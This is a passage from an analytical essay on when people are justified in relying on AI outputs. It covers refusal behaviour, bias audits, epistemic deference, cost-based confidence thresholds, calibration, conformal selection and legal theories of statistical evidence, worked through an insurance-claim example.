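Humility is harder to measure, because a system's refusal rate can change even when its standard of evidence does not. AVA is an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and declines when a checking model finds too little support in them. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed its use from 12 May to 31 August 2025. AVA declined 40% to 70% of queries while its library held about 50 reports. On 9 July the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without changing the standard of evidence, and refusals fell below 10%.

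In their paper on warranted reliance, Karnatak and colleagues conclude that a refusal informs users only if they can read it as a judgement about the evidence. Early users took the constant refusals as a sign of a weak tool. Most of the 20 people interviewed came to value an honest "I don't know", though two still saw it as a limitation, and one of them threatened to go back to Google. The refusal rate alone is weak evidence of humility, because it would have looked just as good if AVA had declined 8% of queries at random.

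For the third condition, Karnatak and colleagues use an audit of résumé ranking that Wilson and Caliskan published in 2024. The audit covered three text-embedding models, which convert documents into numbers so that software can match résumés to job descriptions. Using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, Wilson and Caliskan changed only the name on each résumé. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons and male-associated names in 51.9% of the gender comparisons. They favoured White male names over Black male names in all 27 combinations of model and occupation.

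A recruiter who reads only the top of such a list may never see the evidence that a lower-ranked candidate is qualified. But Wilson and Caliskan tested models, not recruiters, so their audit cannot show how much recruiters relied on the rankings or whether they could have spotted the problem. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may rank differently.

### Setting one's own reasons aside

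If a model is better than its user at a task, her own judgement might only make the result worse. Linda Zagzebski and others have defended preemptionism about human experts, the view that a superior source's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers whether the same holds for AI.

The main argument for it is about track records. Suppose the handler alone is right on 85% of claims and the model on 90%. Over 1,000 claims, always following the model gives 900 correct payouts. Now suppose she overrides it on 100 claims because the figure feels wrong, but her feeling is unrelated to whether it is wrong. The model would have been right on 90 of those claims and she is right on 85, so her overrides lower the total to 895.

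The result changes if she has information the model lacks. Suppose she overrides it on 100 claims where a second estimate arrived by post and never reached the system. If the model is right on 40 of those and she is right on 70, the total rises to 930. The track-record argument therefore works only where the user's reasons add nothing to the information the model has already used.

Lange raises three objections to preemptionism and thinks each is more serious for AI than for human experts. A superior source may have missed something the user knows, and because AI models succeed so often, users may assume the model has considered everything. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority, since a model's output does not show hesitation or self-doubt in ways that would alert them. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis will not understand that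 diagnosis.

The first objection is the strongest, because the arithmetic fails in the case it describes. The second is partly a prediction about how people behave, and Lange offers no measurements to support it. As for the third, a doctor may reasonably accept less understanding if her patients do better, but over the years she may also lose the skill she needs to notice when the model is wrong.

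Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one reason among others, though a weighty one. In practice the user defers to a system of proven superiority unless one of four things is true:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
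4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. A preemptionist could accept the first two exceptions, because a system outside its domain or with a record of bias is no longer the superior source. The disagreement is over the fourth exception, which lets the handler act on the second estimate.

Lange's rule also doesn't specify how hard she must look for reasons to override the model. If the estimate in the file is for the wrong car, she has a reason to override the model only once she opens the file. The fourth exception will never apply for a handler who never opens files, so under the rule she will have to defer every time. Lange does say that experts must stay active enough to find such reasons. That has to include opening the estimate when a payment cannot be recovered, but it may require almost nothing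 for a routine letter that a colleague can correct the next day.

### Instruments nobody on site understands

Hospitals treat patients based on results from blood analysers that nobody on the ward could explain. A demand for personal grounds that ruled this out would be absurd. Karnatak and colleagues try to avoid the problem by limiting their framework mainly to generative AI and saying that it applies less to outputs that serve only as "operational signals". But they include other systems when people treat the outputs as evidence for a judgement, as doctors do with potassium levels.

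A better answer is that a person can have grounds for relying on an output without understanding the machine. A nurse can check that the sample carries the right patient's name and that the analyser passed its control test that morning. She can also notice that the reading doesn't fit the patient and run the sample again. Lange, citing Durán and Jongsma, agrees with the computational reliabilists that trust in AI does not necessarily require transparency. Karnatak and colleagues also allow for systems whose workings are secret, provided there are audits, summaries of the evidence or ways to contest the result. On that reading, they need not object to the analyser.

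A general-purpose language model is harder to cover in this way. The analyser performs the same task every time, so a control sample with a known potassium level tests what the nurse needs to know. The model may read a garage's estimate in one claim and interpret an exclusion clause in the next. A good result on the first task is much weaker evidence about the second, so the user needs more grounds for relying on the particular answer.

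### Can an institution hold the grounds?

AVA's users often relied on the World Bank's name. One policy analyst told Karnatak and colleagues that he did not worry about having done too little research, because he knew who had produced the reports. Users could click through to the cited page, and 17 of the 20 interviewees gave this feature the top score for usefulness. Yet they mostly checked only surprising or numerical claims.

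This is sensible up to a point. The World Bank chose the reports and set the standard of evidence, and no single user could have repeated that work. An institution can hold general grounds of this kind for everyone who uses its system. But the Bank's reputation is a reason to trust the reports, not every sentence AVA writes about them. As in *Lopez*, an answer can cite an excellent source for a claim that the source does not contain. The interviewees reported no mismatches between claims and sources, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they checked selectively.

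Grounds for the particular case can also belong to someone other than the person who acts. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) defines warrant as a relation between a legal claim, an authority and a legal context. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the situation, be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it. This definition does not require the user to have read the authority. In the paper's example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A real rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases but 60 when a federal agency is a party. The warranted answer is therefore 60 days, whatever she knows about the rule and even if only a clerk has checked it.

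An insurer could divide the work in the same way. One colleague compares each estimate with the claim, and the handler who approves the payment relies on that check. She doesn't need to repeat it, but she needs reason to believe that the colleague checked this claim, and a way to stop the payment if she notices a problem. Without that reason, she is guessing, even if the insurer has grounds for relying on the estimate. Some duties cannot be divided this way. Demir notes, for example, that courts have insisted that lawyers read every authority they cite.

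### Justification or justice?

The third condition combines two requirements. In the résumé audit, changing a candidate's name changed their rank although their qualifications stayed the same. This is unfair to the candidate, and it is also a defect in the evidence, because the rank partly depends on something irrelevant to the job. A recruiter who uses the list to judge merit is poorly supported even if she doesn't care about fairness. The first of the four questions, whether the output is supported, already covers the second problem.

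Other failures do not weaken the support for a given output. Suppose the insurer's model gives too little weight to accounts written in imperfect English. A claimant who writes fluently submits a valid policy and a sound estimate, and the handler pays him the correct $4,800. The system is unjust to other claimants, but the handler's reliance on this output is justified. Similarly, Karnatak and colleagues draw on the benchmark IatroBench for a pattern in which a model gives a patient less complete guidance than it gives a doctor who asks the same question. The patient is denied help she needs, but the guidance she does receive may be well supported.

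Karnatak and colleagues could reply that when a system discounts people's knowledge, the user cannot tell what is missing. This is right for the claimants with imperfect English, because the model ignored evidence about their claims, but it does not apply to the fluent claimant. It therefore seems better to count discounted evidence as a failure of support when it affects the output in question, and to treat other cases under a separate requirement of justice on the organisation. An insurer would then still have to fix the model even if it met every standard of evidence for the claims it paid.

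### What it would take to apply the framework

Karnatak and colleagues describe their framework as "normative rather than fully operationalised". It lists what an evaluator should examine but gives no scoring method. The threshold for each condition depends on the context, and they do not say where any threshold lies or who should set it. They consider the third condition the least developed, because researchers have not yet adapted participatory audits, in which affected people help examine a system, to generative AI.

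Some of the seven properties would be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could change the name on a claim and see whether the proposed payment changes, or ask the model whether it is sure and see whether it keeps its warnings. For the link between claim and evidence, Taranukhin and Shwartz offer labels that record whether a source supports a claim directly, by inference, only in part or not at all. They tried these on 42 pairs of claims and authorities from 18 answers they had written themselves, so the labels still need testing on real systems.

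The larger gap concerns the user. The framework is about one person's grounds for relying on one output, but the legal tests graded answers without users, the résumé audit had no recruiters, and the AVA study recorded what people did and thought without assessing whether they had adequate grounds for relying on any particular answer. Karnatak and colleagues list what would count against a failure of access in legal tools: consistent support for each consequential claim, representative lawyers who can verify that support in a realistic amount of time, and an effective way to correct errors. An insurer could test the verification condition by planting estimates for the wrong car in a sample of files and counting how many its handlers catch on an ordinary working day.

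## When is a confidence threshold the right rule?

An insurer that settles thousands of claims may want its handlers to save time by opening the estimate in only some files. The simplest way to choose those files is to set a threshold on the model's confidence score. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs, what a check costs and how many mistakes the check catches.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

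Let *p* be the probability that an output is correct, *G* the gain from acting on a correct output and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. If the insurer does not act on the output, a handler works the claim out by hand, which counts as zero. The expected gain from acting is then

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and this is at least zero when

*p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose that paying the $4,800 claim on the model's figure saves $200 of work, and that a wrong payment loses the full $4,800. The threshold is 4,800 / 5,000 = 0.96. At that threshold, the insurer makes 24 correct payments for each wrong one, and 24 savings of $200 exactly cover one loss of $4,800.

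Now add a reviewer who charges *r* per claim, catches a share *d* of the errors and never rejects a correct figure. Review prevents an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*dL*. The insurer should skip it when that amount is no more than the fee, which means when

*p* ≥ 1 − *r* / (*dL*)

With a fee of $60, the threshold for a perfect reviewer is 1 − 60 / 4,800 = 0.9875. For one who catches half the errors it is 1 − 60 / 2,400 = 0.975. The expected gain per claim works out as follows:

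| Probability that the output is correct | Pay at once | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −$300 | $120 | −$120 |
| 0.95 | −$50 | $130 | $10 |
| 0.97 | $50 | $134 | $62 |
| 0.98 | $100 | $136 | $88 |
| 0.99 | $150 | $138 | $114 |

An insurer with a worse reviewer should review fewer claims, because each review costs the same but prevents less loss. If 1,000 claims each have a 0.98 probability of having the right figure, about 20 of the figures are wrong, and paying them loses $96,000. A perfect reviewer would prevent all of that loss for $60,000, but the weaker one would prevent only $48,000 of it for the same fee. The insurer loses less by skipping the weaker check, though it still makes the 20 wrong payments. The threshold is lower because the reviewer is worse, so a lower threshold doesn't mean the model has become safer.

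If a reviewer catches only half the errors, the insurer loses money on claims scored below about 0.946 even with the check, and should work those claims out by hand. A reviewer who catches fewer than 31% of errors is not worth $60 at any score. The insurer therefore has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets up the same choice with fewer simplifications. It counts the loss that remains after review, including the reviewers' own mistakes, and limits the share of documents sent for review to what staff can handle. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often reviewers accept a wrong value or change a correct one, so an organisation would have to measure both.

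Sometimes a handler must choose between the model's figure and their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a real person's choices with those of a rational person who always picks the option with the higher expected payoff, and measures mistakes by the payoff lost. If the model is 98% likely to be right and the handler 97%, using the handler's figure costs $50 on average. If the handler is only 70% likely to be right, it costs $1,400. A simple count of bad choices would treat these two mistakes alike. The paper also distinguishes between losses from following the model too often or too rarely and losses from following it on the wrong occasions.

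### Chow's rule

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to C.-K. Chow's papers on character recognition (1957) and on the trade-off between errors and rejections (1970), both cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). In the usual version, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of *c*. Chow's rule, as stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), accepts an answer when its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − *c*. If the insurer measures its costs in units of *L*, *c* is 60 / 4,800, or 0.0125, and Chow's threshold is 0.9875, the same as with the perfect reviewer.

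*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of refusing vary from case to case. An insurer needs this flexibility because its losses vary. If the most it could lose on a claim were $900, the threshold with a perfect reviewer would fall to about 0.93.

Chow's rule requires knowing only whether an output's probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. Near the threshold, however, a small error can change the decision. Chow assumed the probabilities were completely known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong.

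### How well calibrated are current models?

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group outputs into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. A model that scores everything 0.99 and is right 88% of the time has an error of 0.11. If it scored everything 0.88, its error would be zero, but the scores would be useless for choosing which claims to check. Researchers therefore also report how often a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The mammography model scored 0.98 on this second measure, where 0.5 is chance.

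Two common ways to get the score are to ask the model to state its confidence and to compute a score from token probabilities, the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text it writes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated while the other is not.

The better recent models state their confidence fairly accurately on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 at its standard setting had a calibration error of 0.067, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 83%, but had a higher calibration error of 0.086. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, had a calibration error of 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any of them.

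Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models 102 questions about charts. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9 out of 100, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro's averaged 97.8, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol, but its stated confidence averaged only 89.3. An insurer that replaced one model with another and kept the same threshold could get a very different error rate.

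Calibration can also be very poor on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that proved suitable for the test, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). The model made these forecasts before starting work, which is harder than scoring a finished answer. The forecasts were still some help in deciding where to start. The ranking measure was 0.71, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above, compared with 5 of the other 70.

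Token probabilities are not a dependable improvement:

- *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared both kinds of score on multiple-choice questions. In African languages the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two were about equal.
- Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open models on four sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.433, and token probabilities about 0.31. But the token score depended heavily on the text before the answer. For the same answers, its average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. It ranked answers worse than stated confidence in the first setting (0.568 against 0.702) and better in the second (0.757).

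A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In a small check on 48 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, yet its most frequent answer was right on only 58%. If a model misreads an estimate the same way each time, its wrong answers will agree perfectly.

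Even the best of these results is too imprecise for the payout decision. If the model scores the $4,800 at 0.98 but is overconfident by 7 percentage points, the true probability is 0.91, and paying at once loses $250 on average instead of gaining $100. The published figures are averages over all scores, so the gap near the top could be smaller or larger. The insurer can find out only by comparing the model's scores with results on its own claims.

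### Conformal selection

Selective prediction uses past results to set a confidence threshold above which a system answers and below which it abstains. The system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The obvious way to set the threshold is to take old cases with known answers and find the lowest score above which the error rate stayed within the target. But Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, note that a threshold chosen this way may fail on a different model, task or sample. In *DelistBench* (2026), a test of models that fill in a database of corporate events, a threshold set for a 5% error rate gave GPT-5.6 Luna a 6.8% error rate on new cases.

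Conformal selection adds a guarantee. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for shortlisting job candidates and drugs, and Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, adapted it to the outputs of language models. An insurer would use it like this:

1. Fix the model and the way it scores outputs.
2. Collect *n* old claims with known correct payouts, which played no part in building the score. These are the calibration claims.
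3. For each new claim, count the calibration claims on which the model was wrong but scored at least as high. Add one and divide by *n* + 1. The result is the claim's conformal p-value.
4. Put the *m* new claims in order, smallest p-value first. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, where α is the target error rate, and accept the first *k* claims.

Suppose there are 999 calibration claims and 100 new ones, and the target is 5%. The new claims are ranked by score, highest first. The model was wrong on 19 calibration claims that scored at least as high as the 40th new claim, so that claim's p-value is (19 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.02. Its limit is 0.05 × 40 / 100, also 0.02. If no later claim meets its own limit, the insurer accepts the first 40. About 2% of the calibration claims were wrong and scored this high, so about 2 of the 100 new claims should also be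 wrong and score this high, and 2 is 5% of the 40 accepted.

The method guarantees that, on average, the share of wrong outputs among those accepted is no higher than α. This holds for any model and any score, however badly calibrated, because the method uses only the order of the scores. If the score ranks outputs poorly, the method accepts few or none.

Other conformal methods do not give this protection. The best-known kind produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 90% of all cases. Jin and Candès used such sets to pick promising drugs from a collection in which 3% were active against HIV. The sets were right about as often as promised over the whole collection, but about 80% of the drugs picked were inactive. The overall rate stayed high despite these errors because the sets were right about thousands of other inactive drugs and only a few drugs were picked.

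Conformal selection can hide errors in the same way at a lower level. Its guarantee covers the accepted claims as a group, on average over many repetitions, so the error rate may be higher on one day's list and much higher for one kind of claim. A p-value of 0.02 also doesn't mean that a particular payout has a 2% chance of being wrong. In *DelistBench*, which used its own risk model, Gemini 3.6 Flash had an error rate of only 3.7% on the records it accepted, but most of those records had no event to report. On accepted records that did contain an event, error rates across the models ranged from 44% to 71%.

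The guarantee also requires the new claims to be exchangeable with the calibration claims. Roughly, if someone shuffled the old and new claims together, no one could tell which were new. A hailstorm that fills the queue with claims for dented cars would break this assumption, as would an update to the model.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) relaxes the requirement somewhat. Its method can correct for a changed mix of claims if the insurer can estimate the change and the model is still as reliable on each kind of claim. It also handles losses of different sizes. An insurer could cap its expected loss at $20 per incoming claim, which sets a total budget, or at $20 per accepted claim, which keeps risky claims out even on a quiet day. In a test on AI-written chest X-ray reports, the method kept the average loss close to its target with only 100 calibration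 reports.

Claims that arrive one at a time are another problem, because step 4 compares a whole batch. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) offers a method for cases that arrive in a stream, but it may later reverse an acceptance. That suits a shortlist better than a payment that can't be recovered, so the insurer would do better to collect each day's claims and decide on them together.

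### Results on invoices and receipts

The application closest to the payout comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models read amounts, dates and names from invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate which values were right. The bank's team therefore built a new score based on whether the print was legible, the value appeared where it normally does in that kind of document, it passed simple rules, and a second model had read the same thing. They then set a threshold with Learn-Then-Test, a relative of conformal selection that aims to keep the error rate under the target with high probability, not just on average.

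With a target of at most 10% errors, the new score allowed 49% to 72% of the values to be approved automatically, depending on the type of document. The models' own confidence signals allowed 0.1% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from checking the answer against the document, which a claims handler would also do.

An error rate of 10% per value is still far too high for the payout, which depends on several values. If a payout depended on ten values, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. For all ten to be right 96% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore defines its score as the probability that all the critical facts in a document are correct.

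Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, shows how easily such a procedure can miss its target. He used 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts, of which 49% were correct, and repeatedly split the receipts into calibration and test halves. When he trained a flexible score and set its threshold on the same receipts, the error rate was 12.7% against a target of 10%, and it exceeded the target in 95% of the trials. Errors also clustered, since a receipt that confuses the model once tends to do so again. This roughly halved the amount of independent evidence. More careful procedures met the target but accepted fewer values:

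| Guarantee | Values accepted | Errors among them | Trials above 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| With 90% probability, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| With 90% probability, treating each receipt as one case | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row used a better score than the others, so the stronger guarantees do not account for the whole drop. Only the last row's guarantee rests on assumptions that fit how receipts arrive, and under it the system accepted nothing in almost half the trials. An insurer that bought a system with "at most 10% errors" would need to ask which of these guarantees the seller meant.

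### Where a threshold is enough

A confidence threshold suits windscreen repair claims. An insurer may handle thousands of them a year, each for a few hundred dollars, and the garage's final invoice shows whether the estimate was right. Glass prices change slowly, and the insurer can decide once that software may pay such claims. Requiring a handler to find independent grounds for each payment would cost more than the errors it prevented. Larger or more unusual claims may lack several of these features.

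To be 95% sure that errors above a given score are rarer than 1 in 80, the limit implied by a threshold of 0.9875, the insurer needs about 240 similar past claims above that score with no errors. It may never see that many claims for hail damage with conflicting estimates.

The costs of errors may be unknown or in dispute. The insurer can price a wrong $4,800 payment, but nobody has an agreed price for wrongly refusing an emergency operation. A threshold for that decision would still imply a price, and the people who set the threshold ought to state it.

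Correct answers may be missing for the claims that matter most. Once software pays a claim without review, nobody may learn whether the amount was right, so the insurer has to keep auditing a sample of what it accepts. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated the extra work on three sets of past transactions. Audits raised the share of cases that people had to review from 16%, 33% and 19% to 24%, 46% and 43%. Poor labels can also make a system look worse than it is. When three people rechecked 149 of the values Gurram's system had accepted, they found 2 errors (1.3%), far below the 10% allowed.

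The fraud figures assume that conditions have not changed since someone checked the cases. Allowing for a change of 2.5% per period lowered the shares to 5%, 5% and 60%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) used conformal thresholds to cut Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms about legitimate emails from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it tells users to recalibrate after any change to the model or the prompt. Even the same claim may score differently on two runs, which can move it across the threshold.

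Finally, someone must already have decided who may act. If the insurer lowers the agent's limit from $5,000 to $4,500, the agent may no longer approve the $4,800 payout, even with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.999.

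## What do accuracy and confidence scores leave out?

Two versions of a claims model can be equally accurate and still propose different payouts for the same claim. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement on a public administration task. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions that British MPs asked the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already assigned each question a topic, and accuracy was the share of questions for which the model chose the same topic. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

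### Eight configurations of one model

Yorke compared eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably have chosen. The default prompt described every topic, gave a rule for choosing between them, included six worked examples, and asked for the label in a fixed format. The other prompts left out the examples or the rule, told the model to reason before answering, named the historical period or the speaker's party, or let the model answer in free text.

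Accuracy across the eight configurations ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the configurations disagreed on the label for 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions that all eight answered.

| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, and the same as the human label | 717 | 59.8% |
| All the same, but different from the human label | 191 | 15.9% |
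| Not all the same, and some match the human label | 215 | 17.9% |
| Not all the same, and none matches the human label | 76 | 6.3% |

For the 215 questions in the third row, choices unrelated to the question, such as the answer format, determined whether the output matched the human label. In one, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five configurations labelled this Law and Crime, and three configurations labelled it Social Welfare. Both labels are defensible, but a count of questions by topic can include it under only one.

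Some labels changed even when Yorke reran the same configuration. Across five runs of the default configuration, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. The alternative configurations differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. However, Yorke made the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment without fixing the model version, so changes over time may account for part of that gap.

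Agreement is weak evidence of correctness because all eight configurations use the same model and can share its mistakes. An organisation that accepted every unanimous label would accept the labels for all 191 questions in the second row without noticing a problem. The human coders may be wrong about some of these questions.

An evaluator can also raise the reported accuracy without improving the system. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. This filter removed half of the questions about public lands. The 79% figure is fair for an organisation that automates only unanimous cases and sends the rest to people, but it overstates accuracy on the whole task because it excludes 291 questions on which the default configuration was right only about 40% of the time.

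Yorke also tested a rule that flagged every output for review if its score was below 0.99. With the default configuration, it flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than the 68.5% for all outputs. Across the eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

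This score was the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic code at one selected position in its output, not a calibrated probability of being correct. When the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final answer. The result therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organisation that promises human review of everything scored below 0.99 could easily make the same mistake, and its reviewers would see almost none of the errors.

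How much the choice of configuration matters depends on how the results will be used. The same five topics were the most common under all eight configurations, so any of them would do for a rough picture of what Parliament asked about. But a report on which topic came first would depend on the configuration, because International Affairs overtook Government Operations under three of them.

### A lottery ticket and a newspaper

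Even if an insurer fixed these problems and had a stable, well-calibrated score, some philosophers would deny that a high score alone is enough to act on in a particular case.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lottery tickets. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but the owner has not heard the result. She would be right to bet heavily against her ticket, but most people would deny that she knows it has lost. The second ticket had better odds, perhaps one in a thousand, and its owner has read in the newspaper that other numbers won. Newspapers sometimes make mistakes, so suppose the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that this owner does know her ticket has lost. Since the probability is the same for both tickets, something else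 must explain the difference.

The same puzzle arises in court. Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* gives the example of a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one has paid. The police stop Joe with one of the televisions and know nothing else about him. He is 99% likely to be a thief, but it seems wrong to convict him. A court might well convict on an eyewitness's testimony and the discovery of the stolen television in his home, even if that evidence made his guilt less than 99% likely.

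Smith also describes a real case from 1941, in which a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked vehicle in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. A civil claim officially needs a probability above 50%, which her evidence seemed to provide. She still lost, and the state's highest court held that mathematical chances were not enough.

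An insurer could face a similar choice. Suppose 100 people claim for hail damage, and each says theirs was the only car parked in a certain street during the storm. A traffic counter shows that one car was there, but not whose it was. If one of the claims is honest, each is 99% likely to be false. A model that gives every claim a fraud score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the insurer no reason to think that any particular claimant is one of the 99 who are lying rather than the honest one.

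### Sensitivity, safety and normic support

Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers and its owner would have believed them. If the first ticket had won, its odds would have been the same and its owner would still have expected to lose. Likewise, the honest hail claimant gets the same fraud score as everyone else.

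Smith objects that sensitivity gives the wrong answer in some cases. A witness with a grudge might truthfully identify a bus but have been ready to lie about it. Her testimony is not sensitive, yet a court that knows nothing of the grudge may accept it. Or suppose Joe stole the television on impulse when he saw the looting. If he had not stolen it, he would not have been carrying one, so the evidence against him is sensitive, but it is still too weak to convict him. The court would also have to know whether Joe is guilty before it could tell whether the evidence is sensitive. This is a serious fault in a rule for deciding what to do, and outcome grading has the same fault.

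Another explanation is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would hold it. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief, but it is unsafe because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later. Michael Pardo argues that safety is the property that matters legally. Enoch and Spectre (2019) respond to him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* and doubt that safety is valuable for this purpose.

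Smith's own proposal is normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the claim were false than if it were true. If an eyewitness is wrong about a bus, there must be some reason, such as a lie or a misleading logo. If Joe turns out to be the one customer who paid, that needs no explanation, since somebody had to be. A court can judge whether a claim has normic support by looking at the evidence in front of it.

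This also fits the payment that was justified but turned out to be wrong. The insurer lost $900 because a reliable garage had measured the damage wrongly, and that error needed an explanation. If a handler pays a claim on a score of 0.98 without opening the file, and the figure is wrong, she can say only that two in a hundred such figures are wrong.

Normic support is not enough by itself. So many things can distort a witness's memory that her testimony may be quite likely to be wrong, even though any particular mistake would need explaining. Smith therefore suggests combining a normic standard with a probability threshold. The proposal would also, awkwardly, rule out convicting someone solely on a DNA match from a database search, since an innocent person can match by chance. Some courts have accepted such convictions, and Smith leaves open whether to reject the convictions or the normic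 standard.

In practice, a handler may find it easier to ask where the evidence came from. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish predictive evidence, such as a person's profile, from diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint the perpetrator left behind. A photograph of a dented bonnet is diagnostic because the hail caused the dents it shows, while the claimant's postcode is predictive at best. Di Bello and colleagues accept that predictive evidence can help explain what happened, especially alongside diagnostic evidence.

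This distinction may also explain why group statistics seem more acceptable in setting an insurance premium than in deciding a claim. Ma and Valton (2023) point out in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* that AI systems already apply generalisations about groups to individuals when they help decide who can have a policy and what it costs. A premium concerns accidents that have not happened yet and so have left no traces, whereas a claim concerns a past event, and someone can usually examine the damage.

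### When a model is right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies these ideas to models. In an example based on research by DeGrave and colleagues, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients with and without the disease come from different collections, which differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The model uses these differences and does very well in tests. DeGrave and colleagues exposed this kind of shortcut by showing that the model did worse on images that paired healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' images.

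In an extreme case, a program can score well on accuracy and calibration without examining any cases. If 2% of an insurer's claims are invalid, a program that approves everything is 98% accurate. If it also gives every claim a 0.98 probability of being valid, it is perfectly calibrated. A ranking measure would show that the program can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, but it could miss the X-ray model's shortcut if the test images came from the same two collections.

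Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model's outputs only if they are in a position to know that the outputs are correct. This requires the outputs to be safe, which depends on where people use the model. Suppose a model reliably distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but misdiagnoses SARS as Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the model would have given the same answer if the patient had had SARS.

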